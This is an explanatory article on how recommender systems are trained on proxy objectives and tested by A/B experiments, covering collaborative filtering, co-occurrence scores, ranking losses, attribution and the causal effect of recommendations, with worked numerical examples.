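# Proxy objectives in recommender systems and the limits of checking them by A/B test

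## How a recommender is trained and tested

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, songs, posts or other items to show a particular person when the catalogue is too large for anyone to look through. The field took shape in the early 1990s. Tapestry, an email filter that researchers at Xerox PARC built in 1992, sorted messages partly by other readers' opinions of them. In 1994, the GroupLens system automated this idea for news by finding readers with similar tastes.

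*Recommender Systems*, a primer by Castells and Jannach (2023), gives the standard formulation of the task, which has a set of users, a set of items, and a function f(u, i) that assigns a utility to each pairing of a user u with an item i. The system recommends the item with the highest f. This formulation doesn't specify what utility is or how to measure it. GroupLens used predicted star ratings as a proxy. Companies today mostly use a score computed from behaviour or text, then run an A/B test, an experiment on live users, to find out whether the new version helped the business.

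### One request, from history to response

Instagram's Explore page is a grid of recommended photos and videos. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the system chooses them in three stages. The retrieval stage uses the user's history, such as the posts she liked and the authors whose profiles she visited, to collect up to 1,500 candidates. These include posts by authors she has engaged with and posts similar to media she has engaged with. A neural network then compares features of the user with features of each item and keeps the best 100. A more complex network ranks those 100 by how likely she is to act on them. Meta lists about three dozen predictions that feed into the system, including whether she will save a post, follow its author, watch more than 95% of a video or press "Not Interested".

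The early stages exist mainly to save time. According to Meta (2026), retrieval has under 100 milliseconds to cut millions of items to thousands, and the models that need the most computation are too slow to run on every item. The stages are becoming less distinct, though. Meta has merged its separate retrieval services into a single neural network, SilverTorch, which predicts likes, shares and comments and combines the predictions into one score before the main ranking begins. Many pipelines end with a re-ranking step, in which the operator adjusts the order for business objectives such as diversity, fairness and revenue (*E2E-GRec*, 2025).

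The recommender outputs a slate, the set of items that the user sees together. The system logs the slate and the user's response, even if she clicks on nothing. The recorded result, such as a click or a sale, is the reward. The policy is the entire rule that determines the slate from the user's situation. Engineers train each new policy partly on logs that the previous one produced.

### Collaborative filtering and embeddings

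Retrieval requires a measure of which items suit which users. The most common approach is collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of many users to predict what one user will choose. In its oldest form, the system looks for a user's nearest neighbours, the people with the most similar tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben gave the same ratings to the films they have both seen, and Ben gave five stars to a film that Ana has not seen. Carla, whose taste is somewhat less like Ana's, gave it three. If the similarity weights are 0.9 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla, the predicted rating for Ana is the weighted average, (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 4.2. The calculation uses no information about the film's content.

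Star ratings have since become less important. Most research now uses implicit feedback, where the table of users and items holds a 1 if the user viewed or bought the item and a blank if not. Castells and Jannach point out that implicit feedback is noisier than ratings, since people do not like everything they buy. A blank is also ambiguous, because the user may have rejected the item or never heard of it.

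From the mid-2000s, embeddings became the preferred tool. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. The model scores a pair by multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results (the dot product). For a user with the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a camping stove at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a novel at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the stove ranks higher. Real embeddings are longer, and nobody decides in advance what the coordinates mean. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers until the dot products match the known entries of the table as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values to keep the model from memorising the data. Users are then close to the items that suit them, so the system can find candidates by searching for nearby points, which computers can do quickly even over millions of items.

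Collaborative filtering works poorly for new items because they have no interaction history. Content-based methods can recommend these items by comparing descriptions, tags or genres, and production systems usually combine the two approaches.

### Browsing logs and response logs

Two quite different records can go into training. Rohde, Bonner and colleagues (2018), in *RecoGym*, a simulator of online shopping and advertising, distinguish organic sessions, in which a user browses a shop unprompted, from bandit sessions, in which the system recommends something and records the response. ("Bandit" comes from the statistical problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.) Their example follows one user over six steps:

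| Step | Session | Product viewed | Product recommended | Clicked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | organic | 104 | | |
| 1 | organic | 52 | | |
| 2 | organic | 71 | | |
| 3 | bandit | | 42 | no |
| 4 | bandit | | 52 | yes |
| 5 | organic | 52 | | |

Only steps 3 and 4 contain evidence about the effect of a recommendation, because the other four show what the user looks at without one.

A recommender can be trained on browsing logs, which are plentiful and cover most of the catalogue, by hiding the last item in each session and rewarding the model for guessing it. Sakhi and Rohde (2020), in *BLOB*, a model that combines browsing logs with logs of past recommendations, object that completing a session is not the same task as recommending. If people who viewed the same items as a user usually go on to view product *a* rather than product *b*, then *a* is probably the better recommendation.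 But if the user already knows about *a* and has missed *b* only because she has never heard of it, *b* is the more valuable suggestion.

Response logs are direct evidence of how people respond to recommendations, but they contain a lot of data on the items that the previous policy favoured and almost none on the rest. Sakhi and Rohde give the example of rice and a phone. Browsing logs may show that people rarely view the two in one session, but response logs will probably contain very few cases of a phone being recommended to someone with rice in their history. The conclusion that this is a poor recommendation therefore has to come from the browsing data and an assumption about how browsing relates to responses.

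The RecoGym simulator can be used to test that assumption. In it, the chance of a click on a recommended product is an increasing function of the user's organic interest in it plus some random noise. With no noise, browsing data alone are enough to rank the recommendations correctly. As the noise grows, that ranking becomes less accurate. A company with only browsing logs can't tell how much noise affects clicks on its own recommendations.

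In practice, records of what users chose on their own are also mixed with records of what a recommender suggested. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the streaming service Yandex.Music that marks every event as organic or recommendation-driven. Of its 4.65 billion listens, 48.74% came from recommendations, so it would be wrong to treat nearly half of the listening history as a record of spontaneous taste.

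### The A/B test

An A/B test compares two policies on live users. The company randomly assigns each user to group A, which gets the current policy, or group B, which gets the new one. It picks a test metric, such as purchases or time spent, and after some days compares the average per user in each group. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything except the policy, so the company can credit the policy with any difference too large to be luck.

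Jeunen (2025) sets out the standard arithmetic in *t-Testing the Waters*. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. Its standard error is the square root of (variance in A / users in A + variance in B / users in B), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, and 2.0% of them buy something in A and 2.2% in B. The difference is 0.2 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.064, so the interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.33 percentage points. Because the interval excludes zero, the team would normally ship the new policy. If the two policies were equally good, an interval built this way would still exclude zero about one time in twenty.

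An A/B test is a strong design, but it relies on assumptions that recommenders may not fully meet. It also provides little information, because it reduces every slate a user saw and every response they gave to a single number before comparing the policies. The team learns which of the two policies did better on the metric, but almost nothing about what a third policy should look like.

### Pseudo-utility, or shooting in the dark

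So where does the policy in group B come from? In principle a company could write down the outcome it wants as a utility U, and use its logs D to work out which policy f would produce the most of it on average:

f\* = argmax over f of E[U | f, D]

Here "argmax" means "the choice that makes the following quantity largest" and E stands for the expected value. Hardly anyone does this, because the logged rewards are far too sparse to support the estimate. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, writes what teams do instead as

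f\* = argmax over f of Ũ(f)

where Ũ ("U-tilde") is a pseudo-utility, a heuristic score that takes the place of the real outcome. The change goes deeper than a swap of one target for another. D has vanished from the formula as well. Teams often compute Ũ on data that contain no recommendation outcomes whatsoever: how often two products turn up in the same session, or whether a language model finds an item similar to the user's history. The optimisation may be flawless, and the policy will still be only as good as the guess behind Ũ.

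Rohde calls the practice "shooting in the dark", referring to the step before the test. A team thinks of a proxy, trains a policy to maximise it, and tests that policy against the current one. If the metric rises, the team keeps the new policy; if not, it thinks of another proxy. The test is rigorous, but success depends on whether the new proxy happens to track performance better than the old one did. Rohde writes that "no principle exists to identify if one proxy is better than another offline", meaning from stored data, before any user has seen the result.

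That is a strong claim, and it comes from a position paper. Teams do have offline metrics, such as the share of hidden items that a model guesses correctly, and they use them to screen candidates. The weaker claim, that such metrics are an unreliable guide, has more support. Rohde and colleagues wrote in 2018 that practitioners were increasingly reporting poor correlation between offline metrics and live performance, although this is the same researcher relaying reports from others in the industry. Rohde still describes the practitioners' method as deserving of respect, given how hard the alternative is.

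Many systems use a pseudo-utility only to generate candidates, and a model trained on real clicks to make the final selection. The pseudo-utility then determines which items the click model can select from.

### Three layers in one shop

A test at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products, illustrates the whole process. A shopper looking at a lamp sees a row of up to 16 similar items. The system retrieves them with a model that learns embeddings from browsing sessions, so products count as similar if they appear in similar sessions. It then removes unavailable products, scores the rest and sorts them. In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) trained three versions of the scoring model to predict clicks, additions to the cart, and orders, respectively. Each version had the same input features and three million training examples.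 The test ran for twelve days in spring 2025 and compared the three versions with a baseline that sorted by session similarity alone. The row was displayed about 1.8 million times per group.

The order-trained model raised the value of goods sold more than five times as much as the click-trained model did, and it also caused a small but significant drop in clicks. The click-trained model did not significantly increase even clicks. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, because session similarity already captures most of what people click on. The test covered one company for less than two weeks, and they do not claim that the numbers apply to other shops, though they report that their earlier tests agree.

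The pseudo-utility here is the score that sorts the lamps, which is session similarity in the baseline and the predicted chance of a click in one of the variants. Clicks are real responses, so that variant relies less on guesswork, but they are still only a proxy for the sales the shop wants. The test metric is the quantity the team compares between groups, here mainly the value of goods sold. User value is how good the recommendations are for the shopper by her own considered judgement, for example whether she is glad six months later that she bought this lamp rather than another. Nobody observes user value directly, and the team did not try to measure it in this test.

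Any two of these can diverge. The results show the pseudo-utility diverging from the test metric, since ranking by predicted clicks was a poor way to raise sales. A divergence between the test metric and user value would not show up, because a lamp that disappoints its buyer adds as much to twelve days of sales as one she loves. The pseudo-utility can also diverge from user value. Weiss and colleagues warn that ranking by clicks may favour clickbait, products that attract attention but have little relevance to the customer, while session similarity can give a low rank to a little-known lamp that would have suited her perfectly.

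Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure as a target. The law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the measure, or proxy, plus a discrepancy. Pushing the proxy ever higher can then drive the goal to its maximum or its minimum, depending on how the discrepancy behaves.

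## Why teams do not optimise the true outcome directly

Teams train on proxies mainly because they have too little evidence about which recommendations would serve their true goal, even when that goal is clear. The advertising company Criteo succeeds if its clients sell more, but it still trains on a proxy, as Benhalloum, Genthial and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recommendation Using Reward Modelling and Sophisticated Practical Compromises*. Video and music services also struggle to define their goal precisely, because they cannot observe directly whether a user is satisfied. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) contrasts these services with robotics, where a simulator can score a new design immediately, while a recommender team waits days or weeks for noisy evidence.

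### The full problem

The expression E[U | f, D] hides the passage of time. A user sees a slate, responds, sees another, and perhaps returns next week. Rohde writes out the whole sequence. Let s₀ be everything the system knows about a user before its first recommendation, s₁ what she does after the first slate, s₂ what she does after the second, and so on to the last step, T. The policy f is a series of rules, one per step, and each rule picks the next slate from everything that has happened so far. The best policy is

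f\* = argmax over f of ∫ U(s₀, …, s_T) × P(s₀, …, s_T | f, D) ds₀ … ds_T

Here P is the probability, given the logs D, that a user under policy f will have a particular history, and U is the value the company puts on that history. U might be a year's sales or the number of weeks in which the user came back. The integral adds up value times probability over all possible histories. The formula does not require U to equal the history's value to the user.

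To optimise the true outcome directly, a team would have to estimate how users respond to every slate (set of recommended items) after every possible history, then plan ahead to find the best series of rules for choosing slates. Rohde knows of no serious attempt to do both. Estimation is the harder problem. If the old policy always showed the same slate in a given situation, the logs contain no responses to any other slate in that situation. Random recommendations help only slightly, because 1,000 items allow a billion sequences of three recommendations, and the logs will lack nearly all of them.

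Some companies do plan over several steps with reinforcement learning, which learns a series of decisions from their accumulated reward. Rohde objects that these methods either experiment on live users or replace the estimation step with very crude formulas. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a model to assemble a whole series of recommendations for long-term satisfaction, but lists extremely sparse feedback, uncertain rewards and the limits of offline evaluation among the barriers to deployment. Netflix chose instead to give more weight in training to the kinds of engagement that tend to precede long-term satisfaction. *GenRec* (2026), which describes Netflix's ranking model, reports that this was cheaper and easier to maintain than full reinforcement learning.

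### One decision at a time

The usual simplification is to set T = 1. The system observes a situation, takes one action and collects one reward. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, and its solution is much shorter:

a\* = argmax over a of E[v | s₀, a]

where a is the action and v the reward. The team now has an ordinary prediction problem. It estimates the reward of each action in each situation and picks the highest, with no planning.

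Real users see many slates, so a team has to split each user's history into separate one-step problems. Rohde spells out the two assumptions behind this. First, total utility must be the sum of the rewards at each step, which makes two clicks by one person worth the same as one click each by two people. Second, the response to a slate must depend only on that slate and on the interests the user arrived with. Splitting the histories gives the team far more data, since a user who saw twenty slates supplies twenty records instead of one.

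These assumptions exclude fatigue, delayed effects of earlier slates, and anything the system could learn about a user from her responses. Suppose a listener would come to love jazz after a few weeks of exposure, but would at first play it less often than her usual pop. A one-step system does not count the later benefit, so it favours pop. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that deliberately keeps the one-step assumption. Longer horizons would require Pinterest to log whole sequences of decisions and would make the estimates more sensitive to shifts in user behaviour.

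### How much data it would take

Even the one-step problem is too hard to solve from rewards alone, as Rohde shows with a toy example. There are 1,000 possible user interests and 1,000 items, and the system shows one item at a time. For each interest, the best item has a click rate of 0.9% and every other item has 0.1%. The team wants to estimate the difference in click rate between the best item and any other with a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

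If each item has n showings to users with a given interest, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.009 × 0.991 + 0.001 × 0.999) / n] ≈ √(0.0099 / n)

Setting this equal to 0.001 gives n ≈ 9,900, or about 10,000 showings per pair of interest and item. There are a million pairs, so a system that recommends at random needs about 10 billion records. A more realistic system gives 99% of its traffic to whatever the old policy thinks best and explores with the remaining 1%. That 1% must then supply the 10 billion records, so the total rises to about a trillion. At a billion recommendations a day, this would take nearly three years. (The figures printed in Rohde's paper, 100,000 showings for each of 100,000 pairs making 100 million records and then 10 billion with 1% exploration, do not multiply out.)

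The precision in this example is stricter than necessary, because the gap of 0.8 points is eight standard errors wide. A standard error of 0.2 points would require only a quarter of the data. But the example also makes the best item nine times as good as the rest, which is generous. If the best item's click rate were 0.2%, a gap of eight standard errors would take about 190,000 showings per pair.

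Random logging in practice is on a much smaller scale. For two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into some users' feeds. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset, which has 1,186,059 random showings of 7,583 videos, or about 156 per video before any division of users by interest. The same users' ordinary feeds drew on 32 million videos over about a month. The Open Bandit dataset, which Gao and colleagues list for comparison, has about 34,000 random showings per item, but only 80 items.

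A team can reduce the data it needs by not learning about each pair separately. If campers click on one tent, they will probably click on a similar one. Rohde concludes only that the reward signal alone is not enough to learn about every pair. But the team then has to decide which items are similar, and for rarely shown items it must get that information from somewhere other than rewards, usually from browsing logs or text, the same sources that pseudo-utilities use. Pseudo-utilities also save data by supplying click models with candidate lists, which leave fewer items to compare in each situation.

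Outcomes are harder to estimate for slates than for single items because there are so many possible slates. With 1,000 items, there are 999,000 ordered slates of two and about 990 trillion of five. Benhalloum and colleagues give the example of a shop that sells five phones, five books and beer, and shows two items at a time. In their hypothetical table, a user interested in phones has a 20% probability of clicking on the slate of phones 1 and 2, 18% for phones 4 and 5, and 1% for two books. To fill in the whole table from logs, the shop would need to have shown slates that make little sense, such as beer and a book for somebody looking for a phone.

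### Which recommendation earned the sale?

So far the reward has been a click, which a team can reasonably credit to the slate that contained it. For sales, viewing time and return visits, there is no obvious slate to credit. To find out what the third of ten slates contributed to a purchase, a company would have to replay the same user's history with only that slate changed, which is impossible. Rohde therefore dismisses the search for a correct attribution rule as "not even wrong", and notes that in medicine it is considered a mistake to blame one patient's bad reaction on a definite cause.

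Many companies credit a sale to the last product clicked. Zeng, Panneeru and colleagues (2025), in *Click A, Buy B*, found that a significant number of buyers on Meta's platform clicked on one product and bought another. Crediting the clicked product trains the model to overvalue popular items that attract clicks. Their alternative predicts purchases of the clicked product separately from purchases of other products, and gives those other purchases more weight if the same users tend to engage with both product categories. In a two-week A/B test it raised Meta's main business metric by 0.25%, although the weighting is itself a heuristic.

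The user might also have bought the item or listened to it without the recommendation. Spotify can estimate how often this happens because it withholds some recommendations at random. Withholding them gives a sound estimate of the average effect of recommending, even though no one can tell what caused a particular stream. But Spotify credits a recommendation only with streams in the next minutes or hours, while for withheld recommendations it counts streams over two days, since people take longer to find music on their own. The two rates measure different things, so Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues could not simply subtract one from the other in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026). Instead, they dropped recommendations when the user seemed likely to find the item without help.

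In a test on millions of users, the new rule cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations led people to content they would not otherwise have found. This doesn't follow, because the size of the cut depends on thresholds that the team chose partly to hit a target reduction.

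Retention is even harder to optimise directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define Pinterest's ideal objective as a sum over time of whether the user returns within a set window. They train on something else because returns are rare, come late and are only partly due to earlier recommendations. Among users who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, only about 4% went on to be active at least three days a week for the next two. A model given users' activity on the day between these two periods ranked a user who made this change above one who did not only 65–70% of the time. If a full day of activity predicts the change this weakly, the effect of a single recommendation will be very hard to detect. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest researchers say they knew of no reinforcement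 learning system at that scale that targeted return visits while also solving the attribution problem.

### Items nobody has seen

An item that the system has never shown has no reward data, and a model trained on other items may misjudge it. On the shopping platform Taobao's video feed, only 6.2% of what users see comes from categories they have not encountered recently. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *From Waste to Discovery* that the ranking model overestimates clicks by 14.7% in these unfamiliar categories, compared with 4.2% elsewhere. They suggest that when the model has no data on how a user responds to a category, it treats that user like the average user who does engage with it.

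The obvious remedy is to show people more unfamiliar items and record what happens. When Taobao inserted such items at random, the number of new categories users discovered rose by 0.12% and video views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was statistically significant, so the test established neither benefit nor harm. YouTube has a separate exploration system to give new short videos their first audience. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) added a filter that holds back a new video from users who seem a poor match for it. This reduced exploratory showings by 20% and enlarged the pool of recommendable videos by 10%. Exploration can therefore be done with fewer showings, but the filter relies on the ranking model's predictions about videos that few people have watched.

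Even plentiful reward data can mislead. If the old policy showed toys mainly to parents, and the new model cannot tell which users are parents, it will learn that toys get many clicks and recommend them to everyone. Rohde (2024) argued that causal inference should be trivial for recommenders, since a company can record everything its system used to choose an item, but acknowledged that poor practice often undermines this. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily that happens. In its simulation, a team drops a feature from its model but trains on logs from a policy that used it, and the click rate falls until fresh logs replace the old ones. If both models in an A/B test train on shared logs, the one without the feature stays at a disadvantage for as long as the test runs.

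### The engineers' case for heuristics

Criteo's engineers defend their proxy on practical grounds. For each situation, a heuristic based mainly on which items people view together marks some items as good recommendations and others as bad, and the model learns to rank the good ones higher. Each training step compares only a few sampled items, whereas methods that learn from rewards often have to compute a probability for every item in the catalogue, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions. Those methods also have to optimise through a sorting step, because the system shows only the top few items, and Benhalloum and colleagues knew of no method that handled this well for large catalogues.

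The heuristic can also rank items that the system has never recommended, such as rice for someone with phones in their history. It needs only browsing logs to do this, as long as co-occurrence is a good proxy for reward.

Benhalloum and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure can penalise good slates. In the shop with five phones, it penalises a slate of phones 4 and 5 for differing from the ideal list, although its click probability is almost as high as the best slate's. Choosing good and bad examples also takes trial and error. They report that the method has worked well in production, but they had no reward-optimising system of similar scale to compare it with, because as far as they knew nobody had built one. The heuristic is therefore practical, but it is unclear how much performance Criteo gives up by using it.

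## Objectives built from co-occurrence and similarity

Criteo's heuristic is one of many pseudo-utilities based on the observation that people who look at one item also tend to look at certain others. A team can turn that observation into a score for every user-item pair in a few steps, each of which involves a choice that the data don't determine.

### From counts to a ranked list

The first step is to count the browsing sessions in which each pair of items appears together. Benhalloum and colleagues use a toy catalogue of phones, books and beer. Suppose a shop with this catalogue has logged 10,000 sessions, of which 400 include phone 1, 300 include phone 2 and 4,000 include beer (all counts here are invented). Phone 1 shares 120 sessions with phone 2 and 160 with beer. By raw count, beer is the best match for phone 1, but only because so many people look at beer.

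The usual correction divides by popularity. One version is called lift:

lift(i, j) = N × n_ij / (n_i × n_j)

The lift of items i and j is N × n_ij / (n_i × n_j), where N is the number of sessions, n_i and n_j are the numbers of sessions that include each item, and n_ij is the number that include both. It compares the number of shared sessions with the number expected by chance. For phones 1 and 2 it is 10,000 × 120 / (400 × 300) = 10. For phone 1 and beer it is 1, so sessions with phone 1 are no more likely than others to include beer. But lift overcorrects for rare items. Two products that each appear once, in the same session, have a lift of 10,000. Teams therefore tend to require a minimum number of sessions or shrink the scores of rare pairs.

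Sparse counts push recommenders towards popular items even at companies with a lot of data. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen copy of Netflix's recommender with the version that engineers kept improving, on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The improvements raised overall viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The most niche titles barely gained, which Aridor and colleagues attribute to each title's small amount of data and small audience.

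Next, the team turns the scores into training examples. For a user with history X, the system samples a "good" item a⁺, usually one that co-occurs with something in X, and a "bad" item a⁻, often one drawn from the whole catalogue. A neural network f converts the history into an embedding, each item a has its own embedding β_a, and the dot product f(X)·β_a is the item's score. Training then minimises a pairwise ranking loss:

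L = −Σ log σ( f(X)·β_a⁺ − f(X)·β_a⁻ )

The sum runs over all the sampled pairs, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) converts the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that the good item is the better of the two. For the camper from the first section, the stove scored 0.74 and the novel 0.18. If the stove is the good item, the gap is 0.56, σ is 0.64 and the pair adds 0.45 to the loss. If the sampler had labelled the novel as good, the pair would add 1.01. Each training step adjusts the user's and items' numbers to raise the score of the item labelled good relative to the other, and the adjustment is largest for pairs in the wrong order.

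The way the team samples bad items determines whether popularity counts. If the model is flexible enough, the scores that minimise this loss are

score(a) = log( P⁺(a | X) / P⁻(a) ) + constant

where P⁺ is how often the sampler picks a as a good item for this user and P⁻ is how often it picks a as a bad one. Suppose it picks good items in proportion to co-occurrence. If every item is equally likely to be a bad example, P⁻ is the same for all of them and the ranking follows the raw counts, so a visitor to phone 1 gets beer. If popular items are bad examples in proportion to their popularity, the score is the logarithm of lift plus a constant, and phone 2 comes out ahead. A few lines of sampling code can therefore reverse the recommendation. Benhalloum and colleagues know of no clear way to settle such choices without extensive A/B testing.

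For each request, the system computes the user's embedding and retrieves the K items whose embeddings have the highest dot products with it. Criteo ran this design in production for two months and also A/B tested it. The system served billions of users across hundreds of millions of items, taking a few milliseconds per request. This kind of score can also serve as a reward for training a language model.

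### Replacing the counts with content

A new item has no co-occurrence counts, and items that users seldom interact with, such as advertisements, have very few. The display-advertising system in *LEADRE* (2024) therefore puts each ad's features into a text template and uses a language model to encode the resulting description as a list of numbers. A common way to compare two such lists, x and y, is cosine similarity, x·y / (|x| |y|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The team can then sample good items from those whose descriptions resemble the user's history, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

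Objectives based on semantic similarity rest on the assumption that a user who liked certain items will like others with a similar meaning. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind collaborative filtering "transposed to item semantics". Patterns in user behaviour often match similarities in content. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings of Netflix titles on viewing choices alone, without genre or plot data. *Despicable Me 4* had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with *Minions* and −0.45 with the crime series *Gangs of London*. For titles not yet on the service, they had to use embeddings built from the titles' characteristics and human-written labels. They also note that traditional characteristics such as cast and genre have predicted demand for films rather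 poorly.

Content scores rate two phones with nearly identical descriptions as a close match, but a shopper who has just bought one has little use for the other. Counts of items viewed together have the same problem, since people compare phones before buying one. Counts of items bought together would favour a case or a charger, but purchases are much rarer than views. Sellers can also inflate counts with fake browsing sessions, which don't affect content scores.

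### What the ranking loss discards

The loss depends on the order of items and the gaps between their scores, but not on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose the heuristic's ideal list for a user interested in phones is phones 1 to 5, then books 1 to 5, then beer. The click probabilities below are from the hypothetical table in Benhalloum and colleagues. The last column gives the number of pairs of items that are out of order relative to the ideal list if the system moves that slate to the top and leaves the rest alone.

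| Slate shown | Chance of a click | Pairs out of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| phone 1, phone 2 | 20% | 0 |
| phone 2, phone 3 | 19% | 2 |
| phone 4, phone 5 | 18% | 6 |
| book 1, phone 2 | 6% | 6 |
| book 1, book 2 | 1% | 10 |

Showing phones 4 and 5 lowers the chance of a click by two percentage points, and showing book 1 with phone 2 lowers it by fourteen, yet both put six pairs in the wrong order. The problem is worse across users. In the same table, a user interested in drinks has a 10% chance of clicking when shown beer with phone 2 and a 1% chance when shown two phones. If the ideal list for this user begins with beer, dropping it to third place puts only two pairs out of order but loses nine-tenths of the clicks. A model with limited capacity might well make that error in exchange for ordering the phones correctly for a user who hardly cares which phone comes first.

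The real loss is smoother than a count of pairs, and the damage depends on the sampler. If the team labels every phone as good for the phone buyer and never as bad, the model is never trained to rank one phone above another for that user, and phones 4 and 5 do no extra damage. But then it also learns nothing from that user about which phones are better. A team could weight each pair by how many clicks depend on its order, but that requires the reward estimates that the heuristic was meant to avoid.

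A system that gives each item a single score also can't represent that two items work well together or make each other redundant. Benhalloum and colleagues mention rules that would choose the whole slate jointly and exploit such combinations, but these rules would require a much harder search.

### Association is not added effect

The largest gap comes from the data, not the loss. Browsing logs show what people choose by themselves, but a shop gains from recommendations only when they change those choices. Let Y(1) be the probability that a user buys an item if the system recommends it, and Y(0) the probability if it does not. The effect of the recommendation is Y(1) − Y(0), which *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls uplift. Co-occurrence in unprompted sessions roughly estimates Y(0), which has to be subtracted to get uplift.

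An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A shop has one slot to fill for people who have just bought a phone:

| Item | Share of all shoppers who buy it | Phone buyers, no recommendation | Phone buyers, with recommendation | Added sales per 1,000 phone buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case | 3% | 30% | 31% | 10 |
| Charger | 4% | 12% | 15% | 30 |
| Repair guide | 1% | 1% | 6% | 50 |

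The case has the highest co-occurrence with phones and the smallest added sales. Correcting for popularity does not help, because the case also has the highest lift (10, against 3 for the charger and 1 for the guide). Training on real responses does not help either, because a model that predicts sales after a recommendation would still rank the case first, at 31%. The shop's logs would show 310 sales per 1,000 recommendations, but 300 of those would have happened anyway. According to *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020), most recommenders target items with a high purchase probability even when the owner wants a causal effect. On Spotify, the equivalent of the case buyer is a fan who checks an artist's page every week for new releases. Vlontzos and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict streams will favour such listeners, because they are the easiest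 to predict.

Co-occurrence can still rank items correctly by added effect, for example when a recommendation multiplies every item's probability by the same factor. If that factor is three, the added effect is always twice Y(0), so the item people most often choose anyway is also the best one to recommend. A constant factor is plausible when all the probabilities are small, as they are for most items in a large catalogue. It is much less plausible for the phone case, because tripling 30% would mean that 90% of phone buyers bought one, and tripling is impossible for anything that more than a third of them already buy.

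The Netflix data suggest that co-viewing is a useful but incomplete guide. Zielnicki and colleagues built a statistical model of what two million users chose to watch, with a separate term for the effect of recommending a title. They checked it with a five-week experiment that showed some categories of title more often and others less, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with others. Engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, fell by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% when everyone was recommended the most popular titles, and by only 4% with matrix factorisation, a classic way of learning embeddings from the table of users and items.

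By that estimate, a fairly basic collaborative method captures about three-quarters of the current system's advantage over random choice, even though Zielnicki and colleagues had not tuned it. They also split the difference in viewing between users who received a recommendation for a title and average users who did not. About 51% of it came from selection, or picking people who were likelier to watch the title anyway. Another 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 42% came from picking people who respond to it unusually strongly. Under matrix factorisation, the last two effects were nearly equal, so the older method was apparently much worse at finding people whose behaviour a recommendation would change.

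Similarity can also be used to estimate the effect of a recommendation. *Causality-Aware Neighborhood Methods for Recommender Systems* (2020) uses nearest neighbours to compare similar users who did and did not receive a recommendation, then ranks items by the difference in outcomes. This requires a record of which recommendations each user was shown, and browsing logs alone do not provide one.

A recommendation also takes up a slot that another item could have filled. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's added value at Netflix as what the company would lose if it removed the item and the recommender substituted its next-best choice. In the toy catalogue, removing phone 1 would leave phones 2 and 3 and lower the phone buyer's click probability from 20% to 19%, so phone 1 adds only one percentage point despite heading the ideal list. Removing beer would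 lower the drinks user's click probability by nine points. Netflix estimates these losses from logs in which it randomised some recommendations and recorded the probabilities it used. When the paper compared the estimates for homepage rows with 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. Co-occurrence counts do not provide such an estimate because they do not include what the system would have shown instead.

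### How many clicks would have happened anyway?

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) is the best-known attempt to measure the gap, using Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" lists. It gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, but someone buying gloves in winter might well have searched for a hat next. The method recommends products whose demand is correlated, so it tends to pick ones that shoppers might have looked for anyway.

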